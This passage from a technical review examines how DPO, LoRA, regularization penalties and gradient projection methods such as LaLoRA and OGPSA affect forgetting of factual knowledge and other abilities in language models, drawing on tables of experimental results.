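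A pair's influence $A_i$ grows at the rate $\sigma(-m_i)$. This rate is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.05 once $m_i$ reaches 3, so pairs that the model has learned nearly stop contributing. If the model can satisfy every pair and training runs long enough, the direction of the update depends only on the hardest pairs.

Sparsity in the weights has to come from cancellation within the $\Phi_i$. Suppose the two responses are "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The first five words follow the same text in both, so their gradients cancel exactly, and only the last word contributes. The gradients of two responses with no words in common would not cancel in this way.

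In five models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning. This supports the cancellation argument. The evidence that a few preference pairs have most of the influence is weaker at realistic training lengths. In Llama 3 8B, the most influential 10% of pairs had 52% of the total influence after three passes through the data, but only 12% after one pass, slightly more than the 10% expected from an even split. Yet DPO runs by Mukherjee and colleagues left 63% of the weights unchanged after a single pass.

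The theory's limit on the number of changed weights is also loose. For GPT-2 Small trained on 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato calculate that at most 14 pairs determine the final direction. If each affects about 9% of the weights, 14 pairs could together affect all of them. The analysis also assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step and can turn a tiny gradient into a normal-sized step. So the theory plausibly explains why DPO gradients are small, but rounding is the better-tested explanation for weights that don't change at all.

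Sasaki and Sato also measured interference between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. They multiplied the update direction from one task by the average gradient from the other, and the result was 17 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. This is encouraging for combining two preference-trained models, but a small effect on the model's preferences in a second task does not imply a small effect on factual recall or calibration.

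### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Counting changed weights says nothing about which directions of an update are strong. One can write any update matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

with the strongest piece first. The input directions $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions $u_i$, and the strengths $s_i$ are called singular values.

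*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked these singular values during training in 12 settings, using Qwen and Llama models with DPO or GRPO. In one run on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the largest grew from 0.0014 at step 31 to 0.0170 at step 837, and the third largest from 0.0007 to 0.0059. The rest stayed much smaller but did not vanish. All 12 settings developed a similar "head" of strong directions and "tail" of weak ones.

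Zhang and colleagues tested what each part does by loading either the 16 strongest directions or the remaining ones from two DPO-trained versions of the same model. One version was trained mostly on tasks with short, direct solutions, and the other mostly on tasks that need several steps. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Part of the update | Direct version, familiar tasks | Direct version, unfamiliar tasks | Multi-step version, familiar tasks | Multi-step version, unfamiliar tasks |
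|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 8.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| All | 22.6% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The tail did almost nothing by itself, but removing it nearly destroyed performance on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, removing the tail from the multi-step version raised accuracy from 1.3% to 17.5%. The two parts evidently interact, and a rule that kept only the strong directions would have helped on unfamiliar tasks while ruining performance on familiar ones.

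When the update was restricted to its head throughout training, performance on familiar tasks didn't collapse, but the model learned much less. The direct version improved from 13.9% to only 16.3% on these tasks, compared with 27.8% without the restriction. These experiments all used rank-64 LoRA adapters, so even the full updates had at most 64 directions per matrix. The experiments therefore can't show how unconstrained training would have distributed its changes.

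### Comparing updates with random matrices

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) studied updates without a rank limit, mostly in Qwen2.5 0.5B, and asked how they differ from random matrices of the same shape. One measure counts the directions with a singular value at least 1% as large as the biggest. Another, called stable rank, gives more weight to the strongest direction:

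$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

An update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 but a stable rank of only 1.33. The table gives both as a percentage of the highest possible rank.

| Training data | Directions counted | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Wikipedia articles | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Wikipedia with scrambled word order | 94.1% | 4.2% |
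| Preference pairs (DPO) | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Preference pairs, half with swapped labels (DPO) | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| None (random matrix) | 99.6% | 43.6% |

A DPO update looks almost like noise if we only count its directions, but its stable rank shows that it is far more concentrated, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Describing preference updates as "nearly full rank" is accurate but leaves out much of their structure.

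The control model was trained on the same data with half the labels swapped, which removed any consistent preference. The model trained on real labels preferred the right response in 65% of new pairs, and the control did so in 51%, about the rate of guessing. Their updates still had almost the same shape and size. The directions differed more. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, two DPO runs on real labels had a similarity of 0.084 to each other, and of 0.040 and 0.001 to the control. Shared training pairs account for some of this similarity, and Altaf tested only one small model with fairly weak preference learning. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that concentration in a few directions isn't a sign of alignment.

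Altaf also found that rounding can distort measurements of rank. In a first round of experiments, which stored weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. In the released DPO version of OLMo 2 1B, DPO left 39% of the measured weights unchanged, and only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce. Part of the near-full rank in other released DPO models may also be rounding noise. Rounding doesn't explain all of it, though, because the updates in Altaf's later runs, which kept the weights in float32, still spanned more than 90% of the possible directions by the simple count.

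### From the shape of an update to the knowledge it disturbs

The decomposition into rank-one pieces makes clear why shape is a poor guide to damage. For an input $h$, the squared size of the change in a layer's output is

$$\|\Delta W h\|^2=\sum_i s_i^2\,(v_i\cdot h)^2.$$

The shape of an update is its list of singular values $s_i$. Whether the update disturbs a fact also depends on how closely the inputs involved in recalling that fact align with the directions $v_i$. If the singular values are 3 and 1, the update changes the output by 3 for an input of length one along $v_1$, but by only 1 for an input of the same length along $v_2$. Even a large change may be harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute.

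Altaf demonstrated this with Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 59.5% of grade-school mathematics problems before its developers' post-training and 64.5% afterwards. When Altaf replaced the post-training update with one that had exactly the same singular values but random directions, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The two updates have the same rank, concentration and overall size, so these measures cannot distinguish the update that improved accuracy from the one that sharply reduced it.

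The size of a weight update also doesn't reliably predict how much a model forgets. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while change in the model's output probabilities explained 96%.

A low-rank update $\Delta W$ can change a layer's output in only a few directions, and a small largest singular value limits how large that change can be for an input of a given size. But neither property shows which facts are at risk. To find out, researchers would need to record the inputs $h$ that reach each layer on factual questions, calculate $\Delta W h$, and check whether the answers change. Calibration and diversity need separate tests on their own prompts.

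## Does low-rank training protect the model?

Developers mostly use LoRA to save memory, but it might also protect a model, because it trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. For each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and replaces it in the layer with

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. In the earlier example of a rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $A$ has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and $B$ has 4,096 rows of 16, which together make up the 131,072 trained numbers.

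For an input $h$, $A$ computes 16 numbers, one for each of its rows, and $B$ turns them into a change in the output. An input at right angles to every row of $A$ gives the same output as before training. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

The rank limits how many directions can change, but not which ones or how far. For example, if training makes $B$ 100 times larger, the update also becomes 100 times larger, but its rank stays at 16. Palit and colleagues restored most forgotten facts by removing one rank-one piece from each matrix's update, so a few directions are enough to do real damage.

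### Learning less and forgetting less

The belief that LoRA protects a model rests largely on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The training data was either billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of question-answer pairs. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

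The model learned more at higher ranks. After four passes through the coding questions, it solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. Mathematics needed less rank. At rank 64, the model already solved 62.4% of grade-school problems, compared with 64.2% for full fine-tuning.

The table gives the best new-task scores and the old-task scores that Biderman and colleagues highlight. The two sets of scores don't always come from the same checkpoints. LoRA has rank 256 except where marked.

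| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tasks, full | Old tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA preserved much more than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly more after training on mathematics. A model that changes less will forget less, so Biderman and colleagues also compared forgetting at similar levels of learning. On coding questions, rank-256 LoRA learned about as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less, but on mathematics questions full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

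They also found that LoRA preserved more of the base model's variety in solutions to coding problems than full fine-tuning did. This variety had limited practical value because full fine-tuning still solved more problems than rank-256 LoRA with fewer than 64 attempts per problem. None of these experiments used preference training.

### The learning rate changes the answer

Biderman and colleagues tried many learning rates and compared the methods at the rate where each learned the most. This is a natural choice, but a developer who wants less forgetting can also lower the learning rate of full fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore kept the checkpoints from every learning rate they tried and plotted how much each had learned against how much it had forgotten.

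For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, Liu and colleagues found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held for mathematics, coding and general instructions. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones, whereas we would expect the opposite if training fewer parameters were itself protective. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the most, they reproduced the earlier pattern, in which LoRA learned less and forgot less.

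Full fine-tuning also did better in Llama 2 7B, but that test used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a small advantage for full fine-tuning. It therefore doesn't overturn their coding result at that size. The advantage also depended on using the same optimizer as in pretraining. A developer can find the better checkpoint only by measuring forgetting, which many don't. At the settings people usually choose, LoRA may still be the safer option.

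LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best rate was about 10 times higher in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, and typically about 33 times higher in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). If both methods used the same rate, LoRA could look safe only because it had barely learned. With suitable rates, the difference in learning is small. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA's loss on unseen data in all 72 comparisons in the 2026 paper, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

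*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the choice of learning rate can distort a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, with up to 15 runs per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three percentage points. For one of the two architectures, they then used the same search to choose the learning rates for both methods, and the gap closed.

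The learning rate matters for forgetting too. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for LoRA, and LoRA forgot the most. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Shuttleworth and colleagues suggesting that some LoRA settings create strong new directions that are poorly aligned with the original weights, and that these directions drive the extra forgetting.

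### Low rank under DPO and reinforcement learning

*BA-DPO* (2026), which mainly studies how DPO amplifies a bias, includes a small but well-matched comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on preference data. Before using LoRA on a larger model, the researchers checked whether it behaved like full fine-tuning in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They gave rank-32 LoRA ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. On two measures of amplification, LoRA scored 0.952 and 0.988, and full fine-tuning scored 0.964 and 0.992. The KL divergence was 0.038 with LoRA and 0.037 with full fine-tuning.

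When both methods had learned the bias about equally well, the rank limit didn't reduce drift. The check used one small model and one random seed, and it compared the methods at similar bias strength, not similar success on preferences in general. KL divergence also can't replace a test of factual recall.

Other comparisons measured only how much the models learned. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), PPO with LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning in aligning LLaMA 7B with human preferences. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and found that, at the best learning rate for each condition, LoRA reached as high a reward as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1.

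The researchers explain this result by how little information the rewards contain. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit, so about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trainable parameters. A preference label also carries at most one bit, so the argument may extend to DPO, although the model can also learn from the responses. If rank 1 is enough to learn the whole task, there is little reason to expect a limit of rank 16 or 32 to prevent side effects.

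How much an adapter learns depends on which layers it is in as well as how many parameters it has. In the same article, adapters with 0.25 billion parameters in the attention layers learned less than adapters with 0.24 billion in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, make a theoretical case for protection. For a model with a single layer, they bound the KL divergence between the model before and after LoRA training. Leaving out small corrections, the bound is

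$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\lesssim Xe^{X},\qquad X=C\,\big(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k\big)^2.$$

Here $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix, and $C$ grows with the learning rate, the number of training steps and the size of the gradients. The bound rises with rank, as expected if a low rank limits drift.

But the rank has a modest effect in this formula. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the squared term is 16,900 at rank 1 and 25,600 at rank 256, an increase of 51%. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps more than doubles $C$. LoRA often needs a learning rate ten times higher, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a low rank. The result is also only an upper limit on drift, for a far simpler model than a transformer.

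Rottman and colleagues trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning tasks with GRPO. Models trained at higher ranks diverged more from the starting model. In these short runs, models trained with LoRA kept their accuracy on the reasoning tasks without a KL penalty. This is some evidence that a low rank can stabilise reinforcement learning, but accuracy on the trained type of task is weak evidence of whether a model has kept its other knowledge.

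DPO can also damage a model when it trains very few parameters. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports capability losses that varied by task after DPO with rank-8 adapters in only 8 of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B. Training adjusted 0.034% of the parameters, and the training objective included an extra term to keep the preferred responses likely. This result doesn't show that full fine-tuning would have done less damage.

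A decisive test would run DPO at several ranks and learning rates, then compare factual recall among runs with the same preference gain. *BA-DPO* comes closest to matching runs this way, but it measures drift rather than recall.

### When a small adapter drifted more

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) found that a small model could drift more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen models to choose among numbered options, using supervised examples with one correct answer each. Their loss only compares the options with one another, so it doesn't constrain the rest of the model's text. To limit side effects, they added KL penalties that keep the model's predictions close to the original model's around the answer.

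They varied the weight of these penalties from 1 to 0, training either the whole language model or rank-16 adapters in all its linear layers. They collected 560 chat replies from each version and counted those that did not end within 1,024 tokens when the original model's reply to the same prompt did. They also had the models answer 231 multiple-choice questions in text and counted answers that ran to a 32-token limit instead of stopping after the option number. The table shows both counts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

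| Penalty weight | Endless chat replies, full | Endless chat replies, LoRA | Overlong answers, full | Overlong answers, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 4 |
| 0 | 20 | 38 | 176 | 108 |

Without the penalty, the LoRA model produced almost twice as many endless chat replies as the fully fine-tuned model, even though it trained under 2% as many parameters. The two models learned about the same amount, with accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of 59.7% for LoRA and 59.3% for full fine-tuning. A penalty weight of 1 prevented most of the damage in both.

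Whether low-rank training protects the model depends on the measure and the model's size. LoRA produced fewer overlong answers to the multiple-choice questions than full fine-tuning did. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty, 9 answers continued past the option number after LoRA, compared with 69 after full fine-tuning. Neither method made endless chat replies more common overall.

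Li and Wagle trained each version only once, and LoRA's learning rate was 20 times higher in the small model and 50 times higher in the larger one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low rank from that of the learning rate. It does show that low rank wasn't a substitute for an explicit penalty.

Standard tests did not detect these failures. Before training, the small model averaged 35.6% on mathematics, instruction following, trivia and word prediction. Without the penalty, it averaged 36.6% after full fine-tuning and 35.1% after LoRA. So a model can keep its scores on knowledge and reasoning while losing the ability to end a reply. Similarly, DPO's loss doesn't specify where the probability taken from rejected responses should go.

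### Adding a penalty on the important changes

If the rank doesn't determine which abilities change, one remedy is to measure which adapter entries matter for old tasks and discourage changes to those. Sliwa and colleagues do this with LaLoRA. Before training, they run the model on some source data, examples that represent the abilities to protect. They then add a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

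where $\theta_i$ is an entry of $A$ or $B$ and $\theta_i^0$ is its starting value. $F_i$ estimates how sharply the loss on the source data would rise if that entry moved, using squared gradients. With $\lambda=1$, moving an entry by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if $F_i=10$, but only 0.0005 if $F_i=0.1$. The method applies the idea of elastic weight consolidation to the adapter alone.

In the main experiment, Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics using rank-16 adapters. They measured forgetting with the same three tests of common sense and science that Biderman and colleagues used. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

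| Method | Old tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=1$ | 62.7% | 26.2% |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=100{,}000$ | 65.7% | 24.9% |
| LaLoRA, $\lambda=1{,}000{,}000$ | 65.9% | 22.3% |
| Equal penalty on every entry, strongest setting | 65.7% | 18.4% |

At $\lambda=1{,}000$, a setting chosen on separate validation data, LaLoRA reduced forgetting by 4.0 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.8. The strongest penalty lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 points, but the score didn't fall steadily as the penalty increased, and many of the differences in mathematics are no larger than the variation between runs. On a harder mathematics dataset, the strongest setting preserved 7.1 points on the old tasks but reduced an already low new-task score from 7.8% to 6.6%.

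The most informative comparison is with the last row of the table, where every entry received an equal penalty. This preserved the old tasks as well as LaLoRA did at $\lambda=100{,}000$, but the model scored 6.5 points lower in mathematics. Both methods had the same rank and number of trainable parameters, so the difference came from how they distributed the penalty. The equal penalty's mathematics score varied considerably between runs, so the exact size of LaLoRA's advantage is uncertain.

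LaLoRA needed only one small batch of source data from each of three datasets. Sliwa and colleagues tested for forgetting on the same datasets, which could make the protection look broader than it is. However, when they took source data only from WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions about pronouns, forgetting also fell on the other two tests. They studied supervised mathematics training, so their results don't show whether the penalty would protect factual recall during DPO.

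The starting values also limit what the penalty can protect. Because $B$ begins at zero, a small change to $A$ alone does not change the model's output, so every entry of $A$ has $F_i=0$ at initialization. The penalty therefore restrains only $B$. It can limit how strongly the adapter changes a layer's output, but not which input directions the adapter responds to.

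## Does steering updates away from protected directions preserve knowledge?

LaLoRA penalizes some changes to the weights, while gradient projection removes them from every training step. Sun and colleagues applied this older continual-learning idea to DPO with OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment). When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, its SimpleQA score fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without projection and ended at 3.35% with it. This is encouraging, though the score may depend more on the model's willingness to answer than on the facts it stores.

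### How gradient projection works

The gradient of a loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the gradient of the loss on some protected examples. After a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, that loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta)+\langle g_{\mathrm{ref}},\Delta\theta\rangle.$$

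If the change is orthogonal to $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the last term is zero, so the loss stays the same to first order. Its curvature can still cause smaller changes.

OGPSA has four steps:

1. Compute a reference gradient for each kind of protected data. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 questions with correct answers.
2. Turn the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1$ and $u_2$. To get $u_2$, subtract from the second gradient its component along $u_1$ and rescale what remains.
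3. At each training step, subtract from the safety gradient $g$ its component along each direction, which leaves $\tilde g=g-\langle g,u_1\rangle u_1-\langle g,u_2\rangle u_2$.
4. Recompute the reference gradients regularly, because they change as the weights move. The interval was 5 steps for DPO and 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has three weights, the preference gradient is $g=(3,4,0)$ and the protected direction is $(1,0,0)$. Projection removes the component of $g$ along that direction, leaving $(0,4,0)$. With learning rate $\eta$, the original step would have lowered the preference loss by $\eta(3^2+4^2)=25\eta$ to first order. The projected step lowers it by $16\eta$, which is 36% less. Projection would not change a gradient of $(0,4,3)$, because it has no component along the protected direction. How much projection slows preference learning therefore depends on how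 much the preference gradient overlaps with the protected directions.

Sun and colleagues prove that the projected step lowers the safety loss fastest among steps of the same length that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. The projection removes the same component whether it would have raised or lowered the loss on the protected data, so it can also discard changes that would have helped.

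With only two forbidden directions, the method can work only if those two account for much of the damage.

### Results under DPO

The safety data were 10,000 prompts from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, the preferred response was a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini, and the rejected one was the most unsafe answer in the dataset. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores out of 100, where higher is better. The first four tests measure safety. Replay added 10,000 general preference pairs to the training data, and averaging took the mean of the weights before and after training.

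| Test | Before | DPO | Projection | LoRA | Replay | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (refusing unsafe requests) | 65.50 | 87.00 | 94.50 | 85.50 | 78.50 | 79.50 |
| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 16.00 | 41.40 | 49.40 | 42.80 | 21.00 | 26.20 |
| Stereotype (refusing biased requests) | 96.74 | 98.47 | 99.23 | 98.66 | 97.32 | 97.32 |
| StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | 44.83 | 63.60 | 72.64 | 68.96 | 46.89 | 50.12 |
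| SimpleQA (short facts) | 3.33 | 1.57 | 3.35 | 0.97 | 3.29 | 2.59 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 34.18 | 31.31 | 34.51 | 31.14 | 32.15 | 31.99 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 73.50 | 73.43 | 72.79 | 73.36 | 73.21 | 74.00 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 63.22 | 63.40 | 61.55 | 62.85 | 62.48 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 88.77 | 87.52 | 90.68 | 89.21 | 87.92 | 89.62 |
| AdvGLUE (misleading wording) | 77.55 | 74.60 | 74.05 | 72.80 | 76.73 | 76.25 |

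Projection scored higher than ordinary DPO on all four safety tests and on four of the six other tests. Replay preserved the SimpleQA score about as well as projection did, but the replay model had hardly learned to resist jailbreaks, so the two methods were not compared at equal preference gains. LoRA lowered the SimpleQA score more than ordinary DPO did.

The safety gains are hard to explain because projection removes part of the safety gradient, which by the first-order argument should slow progress on safety.

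Llama 3.1 8B fits that prediction better on some tests. DPO alone raised its StrongReject score from 56.59 to 97.66, but DPO with projection raised it only to 85.89. Projection also lowered refusals on WildChat from 42.80 to 38.40, though the other two safety scores rose. However, it prevented severe side effects. DPO alone lowered instruction following from 67.28 to 41.22 and MMLU from 71.07 to 66.21, while the projected model scored 63.77 and 71.57. Part of this protection may come from the model learning less about resisting jailbreaks.

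### Facts or willingness to answer?

On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, Qwen's scores correspond to roughly 144 correct answers before training, 68 after DPO and 145 with projection. The drop after DPO is too large to be chance. But the preferred responses were all refusals, so the model may have declined questions it could still answer. The published scores give the share of correct answers but not the share of questions attempted.

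Several results suggest that a model's willingness to answer affects its score. With projection, Llama's SimpleQA score rose from 1.90% before training to 3.05% (from about 82 correct answers to 132). Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters also ended above their starting scores. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts doesn't teach it trivia, so these gains probably came from a change in how the models respond. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU result is consistent with this explanation, since ordinary DPO lowered its score on that multiple-choice test by only 0.07 points.

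Sun and colleagues also varied the protected data. The DPO column below shows how Qwen's SimpleQA score changed when they used only some of the reference data. They repeated the test with supervised fine-tuning, where they also tried protecting only mathematics problems.

| Protected data | SimpleQA after DPO | SimpleQA after supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| Helpful answers | 1.94 | 1.16 |
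| Correct answers to factual questions | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.35 | 3.61 |
| Grade-school mathematics | – | 3.44 |

The choice of data matters, since protecting helpful answers did little for SimpleQA performance. But 200 mathematics problems worked almost as well as factual questions, even though they contain none of the facts that SimpleQA tests. Every question in both sets has a definite answer, so projection may have protected the model's tendency to give such answers rather than particular facts. To find out, researchers would need to count how often the model attempts an answer and run a recovery test.

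The method needed very little data. With only 50 examples of each kind, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 3.37%.

### How fair are the comparisons?

LoRA used a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 times the rate for the other methods. Earlier comparisons found that LoRA works best at about 10 to 33 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the rate here may have been too high. The two-stage experiments, which ran supervised tuning and then DPO, support this. Qwen with LoRA reached a perfect StrongReject score but answered no SimpleQA question correctly, and its instruction-following score dropped to 29.39. Llama with LoRA scored 10.27% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options gives 25%, so many of its replies can't have been valid choices.

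Replay and averaging were each tested at only one setting. A smaller share of general data, or an average weighted towards the trained model, might have kept more of the safety gain. The scores also include no measure of variation between runs. IFEval scores ranged from 61.18 to 64.33 with no clear pattern as the number of reference examples changed, so differences of a point or two on that test mean little.

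OGPSA's headline result is that Qwen's average gain over the original model rose from 16.69% with DPO to 31.44% with projection. These figures match the mean percentage change over the ten tests, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. WildChat rose from 16.00 to 49.40, and this 209% increase accounts for 20.9 of the 31.4 points. In the Llama DPO experiment, SimpleQA accounts for 14.7 of the 20.4 points by which projection improved the average, although its score differed by only 2.8 percentage points between methods. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

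Projection also takes time. In supervised tuning it increased the training time from 109 to 176 minutes, compared with 245 minutes for replay.

### Why a satisfied constraint can still fail

A reference gradient describes the loss only near the weights where the trainer computed it. Suppose the protected loss is $(x^2+y^2)/2$ and training starts at $(1,0)$, where the gradient is $(1,0)$. Four steps of $(0,0.5)$ are all perpendicular to that gradient, but they take the weights to $(1,2)$ and raise the loss from 0.5 to 2.5. Recomputing the gradient before each step would reduce the damage but not eliminate it, since four steps of the same length, each perpendicular to the new gradient, would still raise the loss to 1.0.

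OGPSA depended heavily on refreshing. A DPO run has about 78 steps, since it passes once through 10,000 examples in batches of 128.

| Reference gradients recomputed | SimpleQA | StrongReject | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 80.59 | 59.89 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.64 | 63.40 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 65.04 | 61.92 |
| Never | 1.50 | 65.07 | 60.81 |
| Ordinary DPO, no projection | 1.57 | 63.60 | 63.22 |

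Without a refresh, projection did not help the SimpleQA score. The same happened in supervised tuning, where the score was 1.02% without a refresh and 3.61% with one every 30 steps. Gradient projection memory (GPM), an older continual-learning method, scored 1.06% in that setting.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, separate the sources of such failures. Let $L$ be the loss on the old behaviour we want to keep, $Q$ the loss on the protected examples, $h_t$ the stored gradient of $Q$ and $u_t$ the change to the weights at step $t$. The total change in $L$ is

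$$\sum_t\Big[\,h_t\cdot u_t+(\nabla L-\nabla Q)\cdot u_t+(\nabla Q-h_t)\cdot u_t+r_t\Big].$$

Projection controls only the first term. The second term is nonzero when the protected examples don't fully represent the old behaviour, and the third is nonzero when the stored gradient is out of date. The term $r_t$ comes from the curvature of the loss within a step.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adapters to teach Mistral 7B to label the sentiment of a text with arbitrary codes. They had chosen a small set of old prompts that the model always answered correctly. After projected training, the model reproduced only about 4% of those answers, even though every update satisfied the constraint. In some of these runs, the researchers refreshed the gradient at every step, so stale gradients can't be the whole explanation.

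### Projecting before or after Adam

The theory behind OGPSA assumes that each step is a multiple of the projected gradient. Adam instead divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's typical size. Suppose the protected direction is $(1,1)$ and the projected gradient is $(1,-1)$, at right angles to it. If the running sizes are 1 and 0.5, Adam's step is proportional to $(1,-2)$, which is no longer at right angles to the protected direction.

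*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that this effect brought forgetting back when agents learned a series of games. Its fix was to project the update after Adam computed it.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a language model. Their method, Subspace Tuning, needs no protected data. It allows changes only in the 1% of directions in which the original weight matrices act most weakly, and protects the rest. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 input and 41 output directions, or 1,681 free parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight examples until every version fitted them almost perfectly.

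| What the method projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on general sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Both the gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Even with the gradient projected, most of the change was still in the protected directions. The third row shows that even avoiding those directions entirely doesn't guarantee low damage.

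In larger experiments, supervised fine-tuning on science problems lowered Qwen3 models' scores on general tests by 30 to 40 points. With Subspace Tuning, models of 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about a point of their original scores and learned the new task better. These models learned from worked solutions, so the results don't show how the method would perform in preference training.

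Ma and colleagues found the opposite about Adam. In their sentiment task, projecting the gradient before Adam preserved 97.8% of the old answers, while projecting Adam's step preserved 7.1%. On two other sets of old prompts with stricter scoring, the figures were 54.6% and 3.7%. The model that ended at 97.8% had dropped to 29.9% early in training, so most of the answers it lost at first were still retrievable.

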